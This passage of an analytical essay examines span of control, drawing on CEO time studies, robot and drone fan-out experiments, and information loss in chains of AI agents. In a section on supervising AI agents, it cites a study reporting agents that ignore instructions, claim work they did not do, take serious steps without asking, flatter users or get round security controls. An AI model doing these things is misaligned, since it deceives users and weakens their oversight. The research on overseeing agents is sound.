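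In *The Proverbs of Administration*, Herbert Simon (1946) compared the accepted principles of administration to proverbs, which tend to come in contradictory pairs such as "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost". He thought the rule that a superior should have few subordinates was empty, because an organization can't follow it without breaking the equally plausible rule that a matter should pass through as few levels as possible before someone acts on it.

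To show this, he set out two proposals for a small health department. The first is to put a chief inspector and a head nurse between the health officer and the other employees, because all eleven employees report to the officer, who is overloaded with detail. The second is to abolish those two posts and have nine people report to the health officer, because the posts cause delay and keep well-trained people from inspecting and nursing. Both proposals seem sound, and neither rule helps to choose between them.

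Simon complained that advocates of a narrow span had proposed three, five and even eleven subordinates without explaining how they arrived at the number. A state of a million officials needs thirteen links with a span of three, nine with a span of five and six with a span of eleven. If each link passes on 90 percent of the ruler's intention (α = 0.9), the share that reaches the bottom is 25, 39 and 53 percent. Closer supervision should raise α, but α would have to reach about 0.95 for a span of three to match a span of eleven at 0.9.

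### How many people report to the top

Around 1922 the president of General Electric told a dinner party that eight or nine people reported to him, that this was too many, and that he was reorganizing to cut the number to four or five. Graicunas cited the story in support of his rule. Eighty years later Jeffrey Immelt, then head of the company, increased his number of direct reports. Instead of replacing the chairman of its finance arm, he had the heads of its four finance businesses report directly to him, because he wanted more contact with them and faster decisions.

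Rajan and Wulf (2003) showed in *The Flattening Firm* that Immelt's choice was typical of large American companies. They used a confidential pay survey of more than 300 firms, which recorded who reported to whom from 1986 to 1998. The average number of managers reporting to the chief executive rose from 4.4 to 8.2, and the median from 4 to 7. The number of positions between the chief executive and the heads of divisions fell by more than a quarter. The number of firms with a chief operating officer, the deputy who usually stood between the chief executive and everyone else, fell by about a fifth.

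These firms were large and long established, with 47,500 employees on average. By Graicunas's fullest count, the rise from four direct subordinates to eight multiplied the relationships at the top by about 25. The chief executives managed this partly by delegating. Rajan and Wulf found that the chief executives had not taken over the decisions once made by the management layers they removed. More division heads became officers of the firm, and those who moved closer to the chief executive got higher pay with stronger long-term incentives. Rajan and Wulf took this as a sign that pay was guiding these managers' decisions in place of close monitoring. A ruler who directs more subordinates than before therefore does not necessarily control more.

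Growth, mergers and new posts such as chief information officer explained only part of the widening of spans that Rajan and Wulf found. They suggested stiffer competition, better corporate governance and advances in information technology as other possible causes, but did not test them in detail. Guadalupe, Li and Wulf (2012), in *Who Lives in the C-Suite?*, found that most of the increase in spans came from functional managers rather than general managers, who run whole businesses. A chief executive with more functional heads has more specialists to consult, but also more people whose work cuts across everyone else's, which is the situation that worried Graicunas.

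Managers further down now have wide spans too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The megamanager era*, reports that the average American manager has 12 direct subordinates, nearly double the number when Gallup began tracking it in 2013. One AI engineering division at Meta has 50 employees to each manager. Lichtenberg names AI as both the cause and the justification, but companies have also been cutting management to save money, and chief executives' spans had almost doubled before 1999 without AI agents. The average is also a poor guide to a typical manager's span, because a few very large teams can raise it. In a survey the article cites, three quarters of personnel chiefs thought their managers were already overwhelmed, so wide spans may reflect what companies will tolerate rather than what managers can handle.

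### How chief executives spend the week

The management scholar Henry Mintzberg followed five chief executives for five days each and published the results in 1973. The executives spent 70 to 80 percent of their time communicating. The sample was small, and later researchers used diaries instead of an observer to cover more executives or longer periods.

The longest records come from *How CEOs Manage Time*, by Porter and Nohria (2018). They trained the executive assistants of 27 chief executives to code their bosses' time in 15-minute blocks, day and night, for 13 weeks, and to check the coding regularly with the executives. The records cover nearly 60,000 hours. All 27 executives had attended a Harvard workshop for new chief executives, and their companies' revenue averaged $13.1 billion a year.

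Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2020), in *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, studied 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in Brazil, France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Researchers phoned each executive or an assistant every morning to ask what the executive planned to do, and every evening to ask what he had done. Only 17 percent of the firms they approached took part, and these were slightly smaller than the rest but no more or less productive. *What Do CEOs Do?* (Bandiera, Guiso and colleagues, 2011) had used a similar method to follow 94 heads of large Italian firms for a week.

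| Study | Executives | Method | Period | Time with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintzberg | 5 | Observer followed each one | 5 days | 70–80% communicating |
| Porter and Nohria | 27 | Assistants coded every 15 minutes | 13 weeks | 72% in meetings |
| Bandiera and colleagues | 1,114 | Daily telephone calls | 1 week | 70% interacting |

The figures in the last column are similar but not directly comparable, because Bandiera and colleagues counted calls and e-mails as interaction, while Porter and Nohria's 72 percent covers only meetings. Definitions matter even more for unplanned work. Executives in Porter and Nohria's study spent 36 percent of their time reacting to events, while those in Bandiera and colleagues' study spent 4 percent on emergencies, probably because dealing with an upset colleague counts as reacting to an event but not as an emergency. In all three studies, executives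 still spent most of their working time interacting with other people.

The chief executives Porter and Nohria studied worked 62.5 hours and attended 37 meetings a week. They spent 28 percent of their working time alone, about 17 hours, but less than a fifth of that came in blocks of two hours or more. That left about three hours a week for long reading or sustained thought. They spent 25 percent of their working time on reviews of business units and departments, 25 percent on developing people and relationships, 21 percent on strategy, and 16 percent on structure and culture. Porter and Nohria conclude that a chief executive cannot personally make, or even ratify, most decisions and has to rely on strategy, structure and good processes to guide other people's choices.

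The executives spent much less time with people lower in the hierarchy. Of the time they spent with people inside the company, 46 percent included at least one direct subordinate and only 6 percent went to ordinary employees, or two or three hours a week for a workforce of many thousands. Customers got 3 percent of total working time, less than consultants got, and most of the executives were dismayed to learn it. Porter and Nohria warn that an executive who sees so little of the front line may become isolated. Stalin's office register shows that his meetings were also concentrated on a few people, although he had far more power to summon anyone he liked.

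Some of the executives spent 14 percent of their time on their own stated priorities and others 80 percent. Bandiera and colleagues used a machine-learning algorithm to sort executives' behavior into two patterns. Those they call "managers" spend more time visiting factories and meeting one-to-one with production staff or suppliers. "Leaders" spend more time with other top executives, in meetings that bring several departments together. A shift of one standard deviation towards the leader pattern was associated with 7 percent higher sales, after allowing for the firm's labor and capital.

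That result is the best evidence in these studies that how executives use their time is connected with firm performance. The firms had not been doing better before they hired leaders, and the gains took about three years to appear, so it is unlikely that successful firms just attract this type of executive. But Bandiera and colleagues could not separate the effects of executives' behavior from those of their personal traits, so a ruler without a leader's abilities might gain nothing by copying a leader's schedule. The researchers also estimate that many firms do just as well under a manager, and that the performance gap arises because 17 percent of firms have the wrong type for their needs.

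The time spent on a decision is also a poor measure of its importance. Bandiera and colleagues recorded only activities that lasted longer than 15 minutes, and many decisions take less time than that. The few lines in which Hitler authorized the murder of disabled people would hardly have shown up in a time diary. A diary can show that an executive spent an hour on a budget, but not whether he understood it or chose well.

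### Presidents and prime ministers

There are also records of how heads of government spend their time, but other people usually compile them for purposes other than research. American presidential libraries hold daily diaries for several presidents. Archivists compiled Richard Nixon's from sources such as the logs of Secret Service agents, ushers and telephone operators, and it lists his meetings, calls and movements. Like Stalin's register, such a diary is good evidence of whom a president dealt with and for how long, but it gives little evidence of what they decided.

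Schedules are weaker evidence still, because they show what somebody planned. In February 2019 the news site Axios published President Donald Trump's private schedules for almost every working day of the previous three months, which a White House source had leaked. About 60 percent of the scheduled hours appeared only as "executive time", with no stated purpose. The schedules left out some of his calls and meetings, so they do not prove that he did little work, as critics claimed, but they do show how little an official schedule may reveal about a ruler's attention. Bandiera and colleagues telephoned executives in the evening to correct for this problem, and found that just under 10 percent of planned activities had been dropped.

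Presidents spend much of their time persuading people. Harry Truman complained that he sat all day trying to persuade people to do things they should have had the sense to do anyway, and the political scientist Richard Neustadt built a theory of the American presidency around that kind of bargaining. Truman had to persuade members of Congress and his own officials, who would not act merely because he told them to. A dictator can threaten officials with worse than dismissal, which should reduce the need to persuade them, but he still has to find out what they are doing.

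Studies of chief executives are an imperfect substitute for this missing evidence. Chief executives can sell a division that takes up too much attention, whereas a ruler cannot easily give up a province that is hard to govern. They can also tell from falling sales when customers are unhappy. They answer to a board that can dismiss them, and in Porter and Nohria's sample they spent 5 percent of their time on it. An elected ruler has to win over voters and legislators, who probably take far more time than a board does, and a dictator has to keep watch on the people who might overthrow him. Both kinds of ruler probably have fewer hours for supervision than a chief executive with the same working week.

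### Which hours software could take over

None of these researchers tested whether software could do an executive's work, so the sorting below is an inference from how executives spent their hours. The shares are for Porter and Nohria's executives and add up to more than 100 percent because an hour can count under several headings, as when an executive meets a banker about strategy.

| Activity | Share of work time | Could software take it over? |
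|---|---|---|
| E-mail and other electronic messages | 24% | Mostly, since good assistants already answer or divert many of them |
| Reviews of units and departments | 25% | Partly, by collecting figures and picking out odd ones |
| Strategy | 21% | Partly, by working out options, but not by choosing the aim |
| Developing people and relationships | 25% | Hardly, but much of it would be unnecessary if AI agents replaced the people |
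| Dealing with outsiders | 30% | Hardly, because outsiders want the person at the top |

Decisions made on paper are the easiest to hand over to AI. A system could read the file, summarize it and draft the reply for the ruler to sign. This would save hours, but Stalin's Politburo already decided mostly on drafts that subordinates had written, so the AI would be doing work that rulers delegated long ago. The ruler's own contribution was checking the draft, and he would check even less if he read a summary.

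AI could also save a ruler time by making it unnecessary to build trust with subordinates. Executives spend many hours on this because people who trust their boss need less monitoring and are more willing to tell him the truth. A ruler does not have to socialize with an AI agent to keep it loyal, or persuade it that a reorganization is fair. If AI agents replaced the ministers, the ruler would save the hours he now spends encouraging ministers and settling disputes between them. This is probably the largest saving available, and a ruler who only gave AI assistants to human ministers would get little of it.

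A ruler who replaced ministers with AI agents would still have to make appointments. Looking back on their early time in office, the executives in Porter and Nohria's study most often regretted not setting high enough standards for their direct subordinates. A ruler with AI agents would make fewer appointments, but each would affect more of the government. If he chose one model for the whole administration, he would fill every post at once, and the effects of a bad choice could not be confined to one ministry. He would need to spend time on that choice or rely on engineers who understand it better than he does.

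Ceremonies and crises are harder to delegate because they call for the ruler's own presence. Porter and Nohria observe that everyone connected with a company wants direct contact with the person at the top, and that an executive has to be visible in a disaster. A software stand-in would lose most of its value once people knew it was software, at least for those who wanted the ruler's own attention. A ruler can cut down on ceremony, as Mao hoped to do by giving up the post of head of state, but foreign leaders and army commanders may take his absence as a sign of weakness.

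Porter and Nohria's executives spent about 20 hours a week with direct subordinates. If software handled all their electronic messages, they would gain 15 hours a week. If they spent those hours on more subordinates and still gave each one as much time as before, they could direct about 75 percent more people, raising a span from 8 to 14. If they spent the entire working week with subordinates, leaving no time for strategy, outsiders or thinking, the span would reach about 25.

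Freeing the ruler's hours can therefore at most roughly triple the span. To direct hundreds of AI agents, a ruler would have to spend far less time on each than executives now spend on each subordinate. With 100 agents and 20 hours a week, each would get 12 minutes a week. Whether that is enough depends on the escalation rate and the time per case in Garicano's formula, which can't be estimated from the diaries of chief executives with eight human subordinates.

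## Experiments with one person supervising many machines

Researchers who study robots and drones have tried to measure how long a machine can go without its operator and how long each problem takes to fix, neither of which an executive's diary shows for subordinates. They want to know how many machines one operator can keep working at once, a number they call the fan-out.

### The fan-out formula

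Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from the observation that a robot does its job less and less well the longer its operator ignores it. Neglect time, *NT*, is how long it can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long the operator then needs to understand the problem and give new instructions. The fan-out is

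$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT}$$

A machine that can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention takes up 4 of every 24 minutes of an operator's time, so one operator can run six. The operator gives each machine its 4 minutes and gets back to the first just as its 20 minutes run out. Garicano's formula for the span of control likewise divides a superior's time by the time each subordinate takes up.

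If each machine stands idle during its 4 minutes of interaction, only five of the six are working at any moment. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) counts only the working machines by dividing the time a machine stays active by the interaction time. This gives 20/4 = 5 for machines that stop during interaction and 24/4 = 6 for machines that keep going.

Both versions assume that no two machines need help at once and that the operator notices immediately when one does. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped these assumptions by adding the time a machine waits for attention, *WT*:

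$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

Switching between machines further reduces the number one person can supervise, because each interaction takes longer when the operator has to recall what the machine was doing. The added times in this table are invented, and each machine still works alone for 20 minutes.

| | Interaction time | Waiting time | Machines per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 4 min | 0 | 6 |
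| One minute to recall the situation | 5 min | 0 | 5 |
| The same, with a short queue | 5 min | 3 min | 3.5 |
| The same, with a problem that goes unnoticed for a while | 5 min | 10 min | 2.3 |

Olsen and Goodrich thought that recalling the situation was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots. Recalling it takes longer when the machines differ, because the operator also has to remember what each kind can do. A ruler who turns from a harvest to a border dispute to a failing bank has to adjust much more than an operator with six similar robots.

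The operator also has to choose which machine to help next. Olsen and Goodrich illustrated the options with a guard watching security cameras. If the system shows each camera in turn, the guard may miss a quick intruder. If the guard scans every screen, choosing takes longer as cameras are added. If software picks the screen with the most movement, it shows waving trees on a windy night. An escalation rule for a ruler's AI agents works like this software, and it wastes his attention when it measures the wrong thing.

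Machines that can work alone for longer do not necessarily raise the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that could reason for a long time from instructions in formal logic, but whose operator would spend all the time saved on writing those instructions. The same could happen with AI agents if longer tasks take longer to specify and check. If each agent works alone for 200 minutes and then needs 40 minutes of attention, one person can still supervise only six.

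### Races with simulated robots

Olsen and Wood tested the formula with a computer game in which people sent robots through a maze to find ten hidden targets. Each player had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured the average number that were moving. One type of robot stopped at any obstacle, another bounced off and tried to continue, and a third planned a route around obstacles it could see. Groups of eight people raced for cash prizes.

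| Robot | Fewer obstacles | More obstacles | More obstacles, smaller screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Plans a route | 9.1 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

Better robots raised the fan-out (the number of robots one person can direct at once) about fivefold in the easier maze. A harder maze nearly halved the fan-out for the best robots, so a ruler's span of control might also shrink in a crisis, when more of his AI agents would run into trouble.

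Olsen and Wood could not observe how long players spent thinking, so they calculated interaction time by dividing activity time by fan-out. All three robots had identical controls, so the result should have been about the same for each if the formula was right. The results from races on the larger screen matched this prediction, which supports the formula. On the smaller screen, the calculated time was noticeably longer for the simplest robots than for the others. Olsen and Wood concluded that the formula misses part of what happens, especially when fan-out is close to one.

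Their first attempt to measure neglect time had also failed. They ran robots by themselves and timed how long the robots kept making progress, but the times were much longer than in actual play. Players did not fully trust the robots, so they gave them shorter tasks and stepped in early. A ruler who distrusts his AI agents would have a smaller span of control than their abilities allow. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, argues that older fan-out models often made inaccurate and overly optimistic predictions partly because they mixed what a robot can do with how its operator behaves.

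Researchers still use the formula for planning. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of pilots who supervise fleets of inspection drones, found in trial runs that each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds and that taking manual control took about 38 seconds. By the formula, one pilot could run about seven drones if every interaction took that long. The main study used fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

### Problems that the operator had not noticed

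Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Most were officers or officer cadets, and nine had flown aircraft. Each took part in two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. The drones flew their routes by themselves, and the operators replanned routes, approved attacks and answered questions from a simulated commander.

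A drone waited an average of 35 seconds when it was queued behind another, 82 seconds while the operator was dealing with it, and 264 seconds when it needed help and the operator had not realized it. Waits of this last kind made up 63 percent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Cummings and Mitchell identified them by the operator's inactivity, so they may have counted some moments when the operator was thinking without touching the controls.

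Adding these waits to the formula cut the predicted number of drones per operator by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software. Some operators had a program that warned them of busy periods and suggested schedule changes. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected drones that needed immediate help. The predicted number fell by 36 percent even with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

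Only three people used each version, and Cummings and Mitchell warned against applying the numbers elsewhere. But a ruler still has reason to worry about what they found, because he can hire people to shorten a queue he can see on his desk but cannot assign anyone to a problem he does not know exists.

### One commander and a hundred vehicles

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a system for directing military swarms, reports that earlier work put the limit at eight to twelve robots per operator. The effort of giving each robot a separate order grows in proportion to the number of robots, while a single order to many robots spreads the effort of one order among them. If the operator in the first example directs six groups of ten machines instead of six single machines, and each group takes no more attention than one machine did, he can run 60 machines.

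DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested such methods in its OFFSET program through six field exercises at army sites built to resemble towns. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes an OFFSET system in which the user draws a pattern on a touchscreen for the whole swarm to form, and the vehicles work out their own places in it.

The best-documented test, described in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), took place at Fort Campbell in November 2021 with a swarm of more than a hundred ground vehicles and drones. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and ordered tactics such as searching the outside of a building or surrounding it. Software then chose nearby vehicles with suitable equipment, and each vehicle found its own way. The team could also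 write a plan beforehand and test it in simulation, so the commander could launch a whole phase of the mission with one instruction.

Sensors and a computer model estimated the commanders' workload from their thinking, speech, hearing, vision and physical effort. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2 percent showed overload. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that overload totaled only a handful of minutes per shift. Overload was most common when a commander had to create several new tactics or check which vehicles were available for launch. She concluded that the number of robots may matter less than researchers had thought.

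Adams and colleagues answered the question in their title with "Yes!", which is fair for that task, but they tested only two commanders, both trained members of the team that built the system. The estimates measure how hard the commanders were working, not how well they understood what the swarm was doing.

The display showed each vehicle's battery level, radio connection, equipment and current task, and a commander could inspect the swarm in more or less detail. Commanders usually dealt with whole groups, however, and their information was incomplete. They could not see the town directly, and vehicles lost contact whenever something blocked their line to the radio station. Satellite-navigation errors made the displayed positions approximate. Large missions had too many objects to show at once, so commanders could hide whole classes of them. When a search failed, a computer voice announced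 only that it had failed. To find out why, a commander would have had to look at the vehicles involved, which would have used up some of the attention saved by giving one order to the whole group.

Group orders therefore widen a commander's span by making each order coarser. Adams and colleagues show one mission that started with six groups, a number Sir Ian Hamilton would have accepted for a general's direct subordinates. The software that assigned the vehicles did the work of the ranks between the commander and the swarm. In Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's terms, the commanders got large-scale action from many vehicles but gave up detailed control over any one of them.

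### People who supervise AI agents

AI agents that write software or handle documents fail less visibly than robots, because an agent can produce text all day without getting closer to finishing its task. Olsen and Wood could count a robot as working when it moved, but they noted that a lack of progress would be harder to detect in more intelligent robots.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026) analyzed 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities where people, many of them programmers, discuss AI agents. An AI classifier found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way its user did not expect. In the largest category, 15 percent of these, the agent kept running without making progress. In 13 percent it ignored an explicit instruction, in 12 percent it departed from the agreed plan, and in 10 percent it reported doing something it had not done.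 Complaints that an agent took a serious step without asking were more than three times as common as complaints that it asked too often. People post about what annoys them, so these shares do not show how often agents fail.

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users, who each rated descriptions of five kinds of failure. The failures they rated most serious were generally the ones they thought hardest to notice. They rated getting round a security control and exposing private information as the two most serious. Only 5 of 17 people said they had experienced the first, and 1 of 14 the second, though some of the others may have experienced them without noticing.

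Participants' memories of failures were also incomplete. When asked at the start to describe a failure, only half gave a specific example. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery unprompted, but four in five of those asked about it said an agent had done this to them. A ruler who asked his staff whether the AI agents were causing trouble might get similarly incomplete answers, even from people who were trying to be honest.

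The survey covers one user's dealings with agents in general. Mittal and colleagues did not vary the number of agents per person or measure fatigue, the share of errors that people caught, or whether more agents meant more finished work. Neither their study nor the robot experiments reliably show how many AI agents one person can supervise. Tomašev and colleagues treated that number as an open question and noted that a manager's best span varies with the goal and the field of work. They expected critical tasks to need closer and more expensive oversight than routine ones.

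Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that people should not rely mainly on watching agents as they work. Their example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves every message, she saves little time, and if she reviews only general patterns, she may miss harm that builds up over many small actions. People's attention also drifts during long monitoring. They propose that she write rules, values and conditions for escalation beforehand, then inspect the results and revise the rules.

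The argument is philosophical and includes no experiment, but it fits the OFFSET finding that commanders were busiest when they had to create new tactics. On this argument, the ruler's effort would shift to stating what he wants and checking what happened, both of which count as interaction time in the fan-out formula. Baum and colleagues also note that a manager can ask a human subordinate whether he sees why a task matters and correct him in conversation, while nobody can be sure that a conversation changes how an AI agent will behave.

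### Volunteers, trained operators and rulers

Olsen and Wood's first volunteers were students who received a fixed payment, and some made little effort. When the researchers offered prizes, fan-out rose and varied less between people. A ruler whose power depends on the result has a stronger motive than any of these volunteers, so results from the unmotivated ones probably understate what he could do.

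Other differences make the experiments look too favorable. Cummings and Mitchell trained their participants for at least an hour and a half and gave the main test only to those who made at most two mistakes in a practice mission, but nobody selects rulers for this skill. The sessions were short, while a ruler may supervise for decades. In *From One to Many* (2024), an experiment with robot swarms, people found the task harder when more robots were active, particularly in longer sessions. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators did much worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. A ruler who kept within that limit could spend 420 of his 600 daily minutes on cases, enough for 140 three-minute cases instead of 200.

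The experimenters also gave every operator a clear goal and machines that did not work against him. The OFFSET result comes closest to the situation of a ruler using force, because searching or surrounding a block of houses requires many vehicles to do much the same thing. But in that exercise, coded tags showed the vehicles which objects stood for enemies and which for civilians. In a real town, the ruler, his subordinates or the software would have to give attention to deciding this for every person the swarm met.

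## Experiments with instructions passed through chains of AI agents

In the swarm exercises, software turned one commander's order into tasks for a hundred vehicles. If AI agents did the same work for a ruler, the ruler's control would depend partly on α, the share of an intention that survives one link. Nobody has measured α for a government, but researchers have passed texts, tasks and evidence through chains of AI agents and compared the results with the originals.

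### Where an order can go wrong

In a common arrangement, a coordinating agent splits a task into parts, writes a brief for each subagent and merges their reports. Suppose a ruler orders the state to buy enough grain for the winter and to leave farmers their seed for the spring. The coordinator assigns one subagent to each of ten regions. The ruler did not say how much is enough, so the coordinator picks a figure. If it gives the subagents only the tonnage, they buy the seed as well. One subagent reports that its region can deliver if the railway reopens, but the coordinator tells the ruler only that the region can deliver. If nobody checks the warehouses, the ruler does not learn what went wrong until spring.

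Lan and colleagues designed SearchSwarm, their web-research system of June 2026, to avoid such losses. Each subagent starts out knowing only what is in the main agent's brief. When a brief contained only a simple instruction, subagents tended to search aimlessly or recheck facts the main agent had already confirmed. The main agent therefore had to write as if to a new colleague, explaining why the subtask mattered, what was known or uncertain, and which approaches had failed. It also settled conflicts between the subagents' reports itself. Subagents could not delegate further, so the chain has only one link.

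### Text passed from model to model

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, ran something like Bartlett's retelling experiment on language models. Small models from 2023 and 2024, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, translated short English texts into another language and back a hundred times. One chain through Thai began with a news item about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a £50,000 car. In the version after ten rounds, a bus had been fined $50,000. After a hundred, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock, which also caused an explosion.

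A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged how many factual statements still matched the original. On news articles, Llama's score fell by an average of 0.4 points out of 100 per round trip through French and 1.8 through Thai. Mistral's fell by 0.7 and 3.8. Each round trip contains two translations, so the loss per link would be about half as large. That conversion is reliable only for short chains, because at 3.8 points a round the score would reach zero by the 27th round. Mohamed and colleagues reduced the distortion with stricter prompts and less random output, but could not eliminate it.

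The changes also tend to go in particular directions. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), researchers at the French institute Inria had models rewrite texts in turn and tracked the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. The texts drifted towards particular values, which the researchers call attractors, and the pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. The outcome depended on the model, the instructions and the starting text. If the agents in every province used a model that tended to soften harsh language, a ruler's harsh order would grow milder each time an agent rewrote it.

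### A loss per link from edited documents

The best basis for estimating α is an experiment in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026). Laban and colleagues collected real documents from 52 fields, such as accounting and crystallography, and wrote pairs of editing tasks in which one undoes the other. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge the files back in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original document. The model made each edit in a new session, where it received the complete instruction and documents. Laban and colleagues scored how much of the original content remained after up to 20 edits by each of 19 models, five of which appear below.

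If every edit preserved the same share α of the content, the share left after *k* edits would be αᵏ. The last two columns use this assumption to turn the scores into a loss per edit.

| Model | Left after 2 edits | After 6 | After 20 | Loss per edit, from the first 2 | Loss per edit, from all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 91.4% | 80.9% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 86.8% | 73.1% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
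| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 85.4% | 71.5% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 71.6% | 48.3% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 23.9% | 14.7% | 32% | 9.1% |

Six edits can represent the six links in the chain of command of a state with a million officials and a span of control of ten. The best model kept 91 percent over six edits, close to the 94 percent that Williamson's formula gives for α = 0.99. GPT-4o kept 24 percent, slightly less than the 26 percent the formula gives for α = 0.8.

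This conversion treats an edit as a link and a document's content as the ruler's intention. An entry that vanishes from a ledger resembles a detail that drops out of an order. But Laban and colleagues gave the models definite instructions, so their scores leave out the harm a model does when it misreads a vague one. In that respect, the table probably overstates α.

The assumption of a constant rate of loss is also wrong. At the rate of its first two edits, GPT-5.4 would have kept 56 percent after twenty, but it kept 71.5 percent. The editing tasks often recurred within a chain, so a model may already have spoiled what it was prone to spoil. Compounding α from a short test over a long chain can therefore exaggerate the loss and hide differences between models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were nearly equal after two edits, but after twenty GPT-5 had kept 48 percent and Kimi 64 percent.

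The distribution of errors matters more to a ruler than the average, and Laban and colleagues found that errors were few but severe. Seventeen of the 19 models edited Python code without loss, but Gemini 3.1 Pro kept at least 98 percent after twenty edits in only 11 of the 52 fields. An average α of 0.98 might therefore describe a state in which nearly all orders arrive intact and a few arrive ruined.

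In its follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Microsoft, which employs Laban and colleagues, calls the test a diagnostic tool and says that commercial systems can limit the damage with checking steps and specialized software. Microsoft sells such systems, so it has an interest in saying this. Four models did about six points worse when the researchers gave them basic tools for handling files and running code, though better-built tools might have helped.

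Newer models have improved quickly. Over twenty edits, the loss per edit fell from 3.6 percent with GPT-5 to 2.5 percent with GPT-5.1, 2.0 percent with GPT-5.2 and 1.7 percent with GPT-5.4. The figures in the table are therefore probably already too pessimistic for the latest models.

### One agent, a loose team or a coordinated one

A chain in which nobody checks the work is the worst case. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of organizing AI agents on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. The study used nine models, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave single agents and teams the same total amount of computation. In an independent team, a program simply joined the agents' outputs. In a centralized team, a coordinator handed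 out the work and checked the results. Agents in a decentralized team debated each other, and a hybrid team had both a coordinator and some debate.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Error growth in transcripts | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
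| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 estimate, from the agents' transcripts, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more answers the teams got wrong. The last column divides each team's failure rate by the single agent's, and by that measure the independent team is only 18 percent worse. Kim, Gu and colleagues similarly estimate that teams fail at whole tasks 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Error growth also had no significant effect on success once they allowed for other differences between the teams.

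The coordinator did reduce omitted context. In 8.3 percent of cases, agents under a coordinator failed to use something already established, compared with 24.1 percent in independent teams and 16 to 25 percent for single agents. Coordination also caused some errors of its own, such as misread messages, at a rate of 1.8 percent in centralized teams and 12.4 percent in hybrid ones.

Centralized teams matched a single agent on average because large gains on some tasks offset large losses on others. In finance they solved 63 percent of tasks, against 35 percent for a single agent, because one subagent could study company filings while another read the news. In Minecraft they solved 28 percent, against 57 percent for a single agent. The coordinator would send one agent to look up a recipe and another to check the inventory, when the only step that mattered was crafting the object.

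Dividing the team's success by the single agent's gives 0.50 for Minecraft and 1.81 for finance. The finance figure cannot be a value of α, because α is the share of an intention that subordinates carry out and cannot exceed 1. The ratio reflects both what the order loses on its way down and what the team gains from sharing and checking the work, and the experiment cannot separate the two. A ruler could expect gains when a thousand districts each need their own pension calculations, and losses in an operation where every step depends on the one before.

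The same study tried teams of up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five under a coordinator. These spans are small because the budgets were fixed, so adding agents left less computation for each. A ruler who could pay for more computation would not face that limit.

### The Flag Game

In larger groups, agents also influence one another, which is a different problem. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) had AI agents identify a hidden flag from 28 possibilities. Each agent saw one sixteenth of the flag, then exchanged guesses and reasons with the others in random pairs. In the main test, all the agents ran GPT-4o, an old model by then, in groups of 4 to 128, with 40 games at each size.

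NTT Research's July 2026 announcement, *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?*, emphasized that accuracy peaked at about 16 agents and then fell. The way the games ended is more informative. With 4 agents, about half the games ended in agreement on the right flag, and 26 to 34 percent ended in agreement on a wrong one, depending on how strictly agreement is defined. With 128 agents, no game ended in agreement on a wrong flag, but nearly 60 percent ended with the group split into rival camps.

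Pavlova and Tanaka attribute this to which pieces of the flag the group has seen. Some pieces point to the true flag, some fit a rival flag better, and the rest are ambiguous. In one version of their model, each agent has a 29 percent chance of seeing a piece that points to the true flag and a 16 percent chance of seeing one that points to the rival. In a group of four, there is a 25 percent chance that no agent has evidence for the true flag, so a random early guess can win over the whole group. In a group of 128, some agents will almost always have evidence for each flag, and neither side gives way.

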